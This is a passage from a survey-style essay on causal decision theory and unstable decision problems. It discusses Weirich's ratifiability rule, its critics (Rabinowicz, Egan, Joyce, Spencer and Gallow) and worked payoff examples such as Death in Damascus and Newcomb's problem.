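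It is hard to see why adding P should lead the rule to recommend the counterpart of one-boxing, since the agent does not choose P and P pays nothing if the predictor foresaw O. Weirich could reply that moving from O to D is futile because D is unstable too. But the agent can see that D pays more than O wherever the deliberation ends up, an advantage that neither city had over the other in Death in Damascus.

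Rabinowicz proves that replacing Weirich's test with a somewhat stronger one, "moderate" stability, avoids the conflict. He also describes an alternative, *retrievability*. An option can be retrievable without being ratifiable, or vice versa, but either property is enough for moderate stability. One possible reconstruction of the definitions fits all these claims. An option X is moderately stable if, whenever some Y looks better on the supposition of X, X is at least as good as Y on the supposition of Y. X is retrievable if, for every Y, X is at least as good as Y on the supposition of Y.

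On these definitions, moderate stability requires a direct way back, while Weirich allows a path through other options. O fails because, if the predictor foresaw D, O yields 0 and D yields 1. P fails too, since O looks better than P but there is no direct way back from O. Only D passes. However, some problems have no moderately stable option. Suppose Y looks best if the agent chooses X, Z looks best if the agent chooses Y, and X looks best if the agent chooses Z. Suppose also that after each switch, the option just abandoned looks worst. None of the three options has a direct way back, but Weirich's rule accepts them all.

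A simpler repair may be to require every step in a path to lead to a best option. No path could then end in a dominated option, since the option that dominates it would always be better. In the problem above, D is the best option, at 3, on the supposition that the agent chooses P, and the path back to O depends on a step to the second-best option. With this requirement, the rule would discard O and leave D and P tied. Weirich's existence proof would still work if only a best rival could oppose an option, and the results in his three cases would not change.

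Rabinowicz's other criticisms would remain. He calls following any stability requirement a form of "wishful acting". He also objects that all such requirements violate a condition of *indifference*, under which two acts are equally choiceworthy if they lead to the same outcome in every state.

Suppose an agent can take an envelope with the left hand, take it with the right hand, or take $5. A perfect predictor put $10 in the envelope if it predicted the left hand, $1 if the right hand, and $3 if the $5. Using the left hand is ratifiable, because the envelope then contains $10. Using the right hand is not, because the $5 then looks better than the $1 in the envelope, and there is no path back to the right hand. But the agent gets the same envelope with either hand. Someone who uses the left hand because it is ratifiable is choosing it as a sign of more money in the envelope, which seems to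 be what Rabinowicz means by wishful acting. The same objection applies to the second step of Weirich's rule, which favours whichever unopposed option would be accompanied by the better past.

Rabinowicz says that retrievability satisfies both dominance and indifference. On the definition suggested above, it treats the two hands alike because it never evaluates an option on the supposition of that option alone. Both cities are retrievable in Death in Damascus, and only two-boxing is retrievable in Newcomb's problem. But no option is retrievable in the Nice Demon or the Shell Game, so retrievability could not replace Weirich's rule in giving advice for every finite problem. Rabinowicz had less need of such a rule. In 1985 he thought that stability gives an agent some reason to choose an option, but in 1988 he wrote that it gives none.

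### Weirich's later treatment of futility

Weirich returned to the idea of futile improvement in his 1998 book *Equilibrium and Rationality*. In *Reasons and Incentives* (1998), he considers Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. If the first player cannot randomize and the opponent can replicate his reasoning, he has an incentive to switch from heads to tails, and then an equally good incentive to switch back. Weirich concludes that an incentive to switch is not always a sufficient reason to switch. Pursuing it is futile when each switch creates a new incentive to switch again.

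This does not by itself answer the dominance objection. In the problem with D, P and O, an agent who leaves O for D acquires an incentive to move to P, and then another to move again, so the original incentive could still count as futile. But *Strategic Equilibrium* (Weirich 1998) distinguishes incentives from reasons in general and allows that an agent may have a sufficient reason to switch without a sufficient incentive. Weirich could therefore say that dominance is a reason to leave O even when the incentive is futile, though this would add a new principle to the 1986 rule.

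In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Weirich treats how to choose when several options are ratifiable, or when none is, as an open problem. Hierarchical maximization was supposed to handle both cases. The entry's bibliography omits his 1986 and 1988 papers and Rabinowicz's reply, and he neither defends the rule there against the dominance objection nor explicitly withdraws it.

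## Decision Space and the later debate

In *Decision Space*, Weirich (2001) presents a method for working out an option's utility, including when an expert has to decide for a group. The book did not settle the problem of instability, which Weirich still treats as open in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The book does offer a more careful definition of causal expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general formula as

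EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A given (S if A)).

The first factor is the probability that state S would have if the agent realized option A. This is a causal probability, but it need not be the probability of a conditional, such as "if he tossed the coin, it would land heads". Gibbard and Harper used the probabilities of such conditionals. Their method has a problem if neither that conditional nor its counterpart for tails is true, because the probabilities then don't add up to one.

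The second factor is the utility of the outcome that A would produce, given that S would obtain if the agent realized A. Earlier formulas used the utility of the conjunction of the act and the state. Weirich objected to this in 1980 with a bet that Jefferson City is the capital of Missouri. Someone considering the bet may ask what would happen if they made it, given that the capital is in fact St. Louis. They suppose the act by following its causes and effects, and the state by following the evidence, but they can suppose a conjunction in only one of these ways.

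With these two changes, the result no longer depends on how the states are divided. In Death in Damascus, for example, the two states could be that Death's prediction is right and that it is wrong. If *p* is again the probability that the entry is for Damascus, the prediction would be right with probability *p* if the man stayed and 1 − *p* if he left. Staying is therefore worth 10(1 − *p*) and leaving 10*p*, as before. Using 0.9 as the probability that the prediction is right for both options would give the evidential answer, 1 for each city.

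But the formula does not fix *p*, which changes as the man makes up his mind. Weirich notes in the encyclopedia that any expected-utility principle must also specify what information the probabilities are based on. One can evaluate every option using the same information, or evaluate each option using information that includes that option being carried out. Only the second approach accounts for what a choice reveals, and it still needs a rule for problems with no ratifiable option or with several.

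Weirich's *Realistic Decision Theory* (2004) addresses part of this. According to the encyclopedia, it gives a method for choosing among several ratifiable strategies in a game. Players can use it to coordinate on one Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. The method helps in problems like the Nice Demon, which has several ratifiable options, but not in Death in Damascus, which has none.

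### Egan's would-be assassin

Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) led many more philosophers to work on the subject. In one of Egan's cases, which Armendt examines, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. She is a good shot and doesn't expect to shoot. But she knows that a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and that most people who shoot have it.

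Suppose her probability that a shot would hit is 0.8 given that she refrains and 0.2 given that she shoots. If *q* is her probability of shooting, shooting is worth 6 − 12*q*. At *q* = 0.1 this is 4.8, so causal decision theory recommends shooting. Egan finds shooting plainly irrational, because anyone who shoots should expect to miss.

Weirich replies in the encyclopedia that such cases count only against versions of causal decision theory that ignore what an option reveals about itself. Ratifiability takes this into account, and shooting is not ratifiable because it is worth −6 on the supposition that Mary shoots. But refraining is not ratifiable either, since shooting is worth 6 on the supposition that she refrains. Ratifiability therefore cannot explain Egan's judgment that she should refrain. Hierarchical maximization can, because both options are unopposed and refraining scores 0 while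 shooting scores −6.

Arif Ahmed objected in 2012 that Egan's analysis of these cases would make every option irrational in some other problems. Death in Damascus seems to be one of them if it is always irrational to choose what one confidently expects to cause the worse outcome.

### Deliberating until the options tie

Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce defend causal decision theory by following Mary's deliberation further than Egan does. They assume that a rational agent becomes more inclined toward an option exactly when it looks better than what the agent currently expects to get. So Mary becomes more inclined to shoot when *q* is below one half and less inclined when it is above. She settles at one half, where shooting and refraining are both worth 0.

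In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) argues that Egan misapplies the theory by making Mary commit herself before she has processed all the available information about what her acts would cause. If she loses nothing by thinking longer, she should continue until it gives her no new information. At that point the theory permits either act, and she can pick one. Arntzenius holds that an ideally rational agent would start with the balanced beliefs that Mary reaches by deliberating, and he regards acting on them as performing a mixed strategy.

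Arntzenius and Joyce disagree about regret. Whichever act Mary performs will give her evidence that the other would have been better. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against an act, while Joyce thinks Mary can rationally do something she knows she will regret, as long as it maximizes causal expected utility on all the available evidence.

Armendt thinks that causal decision theory needs neither requirement. At each moment it endorses whatever is best by the agent's current beliefs, even if deliberation is unfinished. On this view, Egan mistakenly holds the theory to an endorsement based on beliefs that Mary gives up as soon as she starts to act on it. Armendt also distrusts the intuition that she should refrain from shooting, because it comes from deliberating for one step and then stopping for no stated reason. Another step would make shooting look better again. He adds that Weirich,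 in his 1985 article, was too quick to dismiss the idea that the theory applies at every moment of an extended deliberation.

Armendt advises people who recognize an unstable problem to "just pick", which spares them the difficult calculation of where deliberation would end. Richter's buttons are a hard case for this advice. Deliberation settles where the two options tie, so you may pick not pushing. But once you have, you can be almost certain that your duplicate did the same and that you have both lost 1,000. Joyce could answer that not pushing was a fair gamble on the evidence you had beforehand. That would explain why pushing is permissible, but most people think it is required.

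### Spencer's envelope

A second problem for this approach is an option that never has the highest causal expected utility but still seems the sensible choice. Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, gives an example with two boxes, an envelope containing $40, and a reliable predictor who tries to frustrate the agent. The agent cannot randomize. The payoffs in dollars are:

| | Predictor foresaw A | Predictor foresaw B | Predictor foresaw the envelope |
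|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Take box B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Take the envelope | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In each column the two boxes contain $100 between them, so whatever the agent believes, at least one box has an expected value of $50 or more. Causal decision theory therefore never recommends the envelope. Deliberation settles at a probability of one half for each box. Yet anyone who takes a box will probably find it empty, and Spencer thinks the agent should take the envelope.

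If the predictor is certain to be right, hierarchical maximization also selects the envelope. None of the three options is ratifiable, but all are unopposed, because the agent can get back to each one from any option that looks better than it. The choice then depends on their values, which are 40 for the envelope and 0 for either box.

Another of Spencer's cases bears on Rabinowicz's objection that Weirich's rule can select a dominated option. The agent points to a white or a black box with either hand and receives what is in it. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expected the agent not to choose and left the other empty. Pointing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor is 90 percent reliable for right-handed choices and only 50 percent reliable for left-handed ones.

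For either box, using the right hand pays $5 more wherever the money is, so it strictly dominates using the left. But the expected payoff of a choice, on the supposition that the agent makes it, is $15 for a right-handed choice and $50 for a left-handed one. Spencer judges that the agent should use the left hand. Weirich's rule gives the same answer, since all four options are unopposed.

If the black box is unavailable, Spencer thinks the agent should use the right hand, because the problem is then a version of Newcomb's. Weirich's rule again gives the same answer. It follows that no measure can be right if it ranks two options the same way regardless of what else is available. Such a measure would have to put the left hand first in the four-option problem, so it would still put it first when only the white box remained.

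This gives Weirich a partial reply to Rabinowicz. Anyone who shares Spencer's two judgments has to accept that adding an option the agent does not choose can sometimes make a dominated option rational, strange as that seemed. However, an agent who chooses the left hand knows that the right hand would have paid $5 more, and two-boxers make the same complaint about one-boxing. Those who reject the left hand can keep moderate stability, as reconstructed earlier, which rules out the left hand but still allows the envelope. Requiring every step in a path to lead to a best option would rule out both.

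Spencer counts the views in Weirich's 1988 paper and 2004 book as forms of *rational pluralism*, the view that rational agents do not maximize the same quantity in every problem. Spencer defends a different version, in which the right quantity to maximize is the best one that can guide the agent on that occasion.

### Comparing degrees of ratifiability

Other philosophers want a causal theory whose advice doesn't change as the agent deliberates. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, calls a theory *stable* if it ranks options using only what each option yields in each state and how probable each state is on the supposition of each option. How likely the agent thinks they are to choose an option then makes no difference. Gallow wants stability on the grounds that a permission isn't genuine if it lapses whenever someone uses it.

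Gallow illustrates the problem with three doors. Door X is certain to cost you $100, and door P to pay you $100. Door Q pays $101 if a perfect predictor foresaw that you would choose X, and nothing otherwise. If you are nearly sure that you will choose X, causal decision theory recommends Q. But you should obviously not choose X, and if you don't, Q pays nothing. Weirich's rule picks P, the only unopposed option.

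Gallow in 2020 and David Barnett in 2022 proposed comparing options by their *degrees of ratifiability*. For two options, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines A's degree as the EU of A given A minus the EU of B given A, and B's degree likewise. Under this proposal, the agent should prefer the option with the higher degree. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, two-boxing has a degree of 1,000 and one-boxing −1,000. In Richter's example, pushing has a degree of −90 and not pushing −1,100, so under this rule, too, the agent should push.

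The following payoffs separate the rule from Weirich's. The predictor is certain to be right.

| | Predictor foresaw A | Predictor foresaw B |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 5 | 5 |
| Choose B | 20 | 4 |

Neither option is ratifiable. Weirich's rule recommends A, because 5 is more than 4. The other rule recommends B, because A falls short of B by 15 supposing the agent chooses A, while B falls short of A by only 1 supposing the agent chooses B. Joyce's kind of deliberation reaches equilibrium when the agent gives A a probability of 1/16, and the agent may then choose either option.

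Under the graded rule, A has the higher degree exactly when its two values in the table add up to more than B's. Here A's values total 10 and B's total 24, so B has the higher degree. With two options, then, the rule ignores how likely the agent thinks they are to choose each one and gives the advice causal decision theory would give if they thought both equally likely.

Changing a single payoff creates a problem for either rule. If B paid a million instead of 20 when the predictor foresaw A, an agent following Weirich's rule would still choose A, giving up nearly a million to be sure of 5 instead of 4. If B paid 0 instead of 4 when the predictor foresaw B, an agent following the graded rule would still choose B, since its shortfall would be 5 against A's 15. The agent would turn down a certain 5 for an option that is sure to pay nothing if chosen.

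The graded rule also doesn't reliably support Egan. With the probabilities used above, Mary's two options tie at −6. If the probability of a hit on the supposition that she refrains were 0.9 instead of 0.8, refraining would have a degree of −8, and the rule would prescribe shooting.

Spencer objected in 2023 that the graded rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent will choose and that has better prospects than any other, given what choosing it reveals. The encyclopedia reports the objection without an example, but a simple case illustrates it. If a perfect predictor foresaw A, then A pays 10 and B pays 9. If it foresaw B, then A pays 0 and B pays 5. Both options are ratifiable, A by a margin of 1 and B by 5, so the rule requires B. It forbids A even when the agent is certain of choosing A, and therefore certain that A pays 10 and B only 9.

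Weirich's rule picks A in this example, but in the Nice Demon it likewise forbids the act with the smaller prize when the agent is certain she will perform it. Weirich defended that verdict by saying that expecting to choose badly does not excuse the choice. This defense is less convincing for the graded rule, because the forbidden option in this example also yields more than B would if the agent chose B.

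### The sure-thing principle

Gallow later showed that any plausible stable theory must give up a version of Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. In its weak form, the principle applies when the agent cannot influence whether some event occurs, and two options have the same outcome if it does not. The agent should then rank the options as they would on the supposition that the event does occur.

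Both Weirich's rule and the graded rule violate this principle. Suppose Death may have cancelled all of tomorrow's appointments. The man takes staying as slight evidence of a cancellation, giving it a probability of 0.1, and leaving as evidence that there is none. If the appointment stands, the prediction is certain to be right. A cancellation would save him in either city, and without one the cities are symmetrical, so by the principle he should rank them equally.

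On the supposition that he stays, however, staying is worth 1 and leaving 10. On the supposition that he leaves, leaving is worth 0 and staying 10. Weirich's rule recommends staying because 1 is greater than 0. The graded rule also recommends it, because staying falls short of the alternative by 9 and leaving by 10. Both rules favour staying only because it is a sign of a cancellation that would help him just as much in Aleppo, so Rabinowicz's charge of wishful acting fits this case well.

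Gallow's proof shows that the difficulty is not peculiar to these two rules. It assumes that an agent who is neutral about risk treats an expected amount like the same amount for certain. It also assumes that one can ignore an option if there is some number that its payoff never reaches and that every other option's payoff always exceeds. Take three options, A, B and C, each of which pays 1 in the state with its own name and 0 in the others. The probabilities of the states are:

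| | Supposing A | Supposing B | Supposing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| State B | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| State C | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

The three options are symmetrical, so a stable theory must rank them equally. Options A and B both pay 0 in state C, so by the sure-thing principle they must also tie on the supposition that state C does not obtain. Option C then pays nothing, and the agent can ignore it. A is now worth 2/5 supposing A and 1/3 supposing B, while B is worth 3/5 and 2/3. B is worth more than a half on either supposition and A is worth less, so B is better, which contradicts the tie.

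Orthodox causal decision theory keeps the sure-thing principle and gives up stability. Gallow concludes that those who, like him, want stability must give up the principle. This is awkward for two-boxers, since the principle expresses much the same idea as the usual argument for taking both boxes, that one should disregard whatever one's choice cannot affect.

In *Newcomb, frustrated* (2024), Rhys Borchert and Spencer make the related argument that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with two-boxing. For example, someone who takes Spencer's envelope can be nearly certain that either box would have paid $10 more, and so is in much the same position as a one-boxer. Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares defend functional decision theory as a way to handle unstable problems, even though it permits one-boxing. The theory evaluates the agent's decision procedure instead of the single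 act. Weirich can instead appeal to futility. An agent who leaves the envelope for box A then has a reason to prefer box B, or even the envelope again, while an agent who switches to two-boxing has no reason to switch back.
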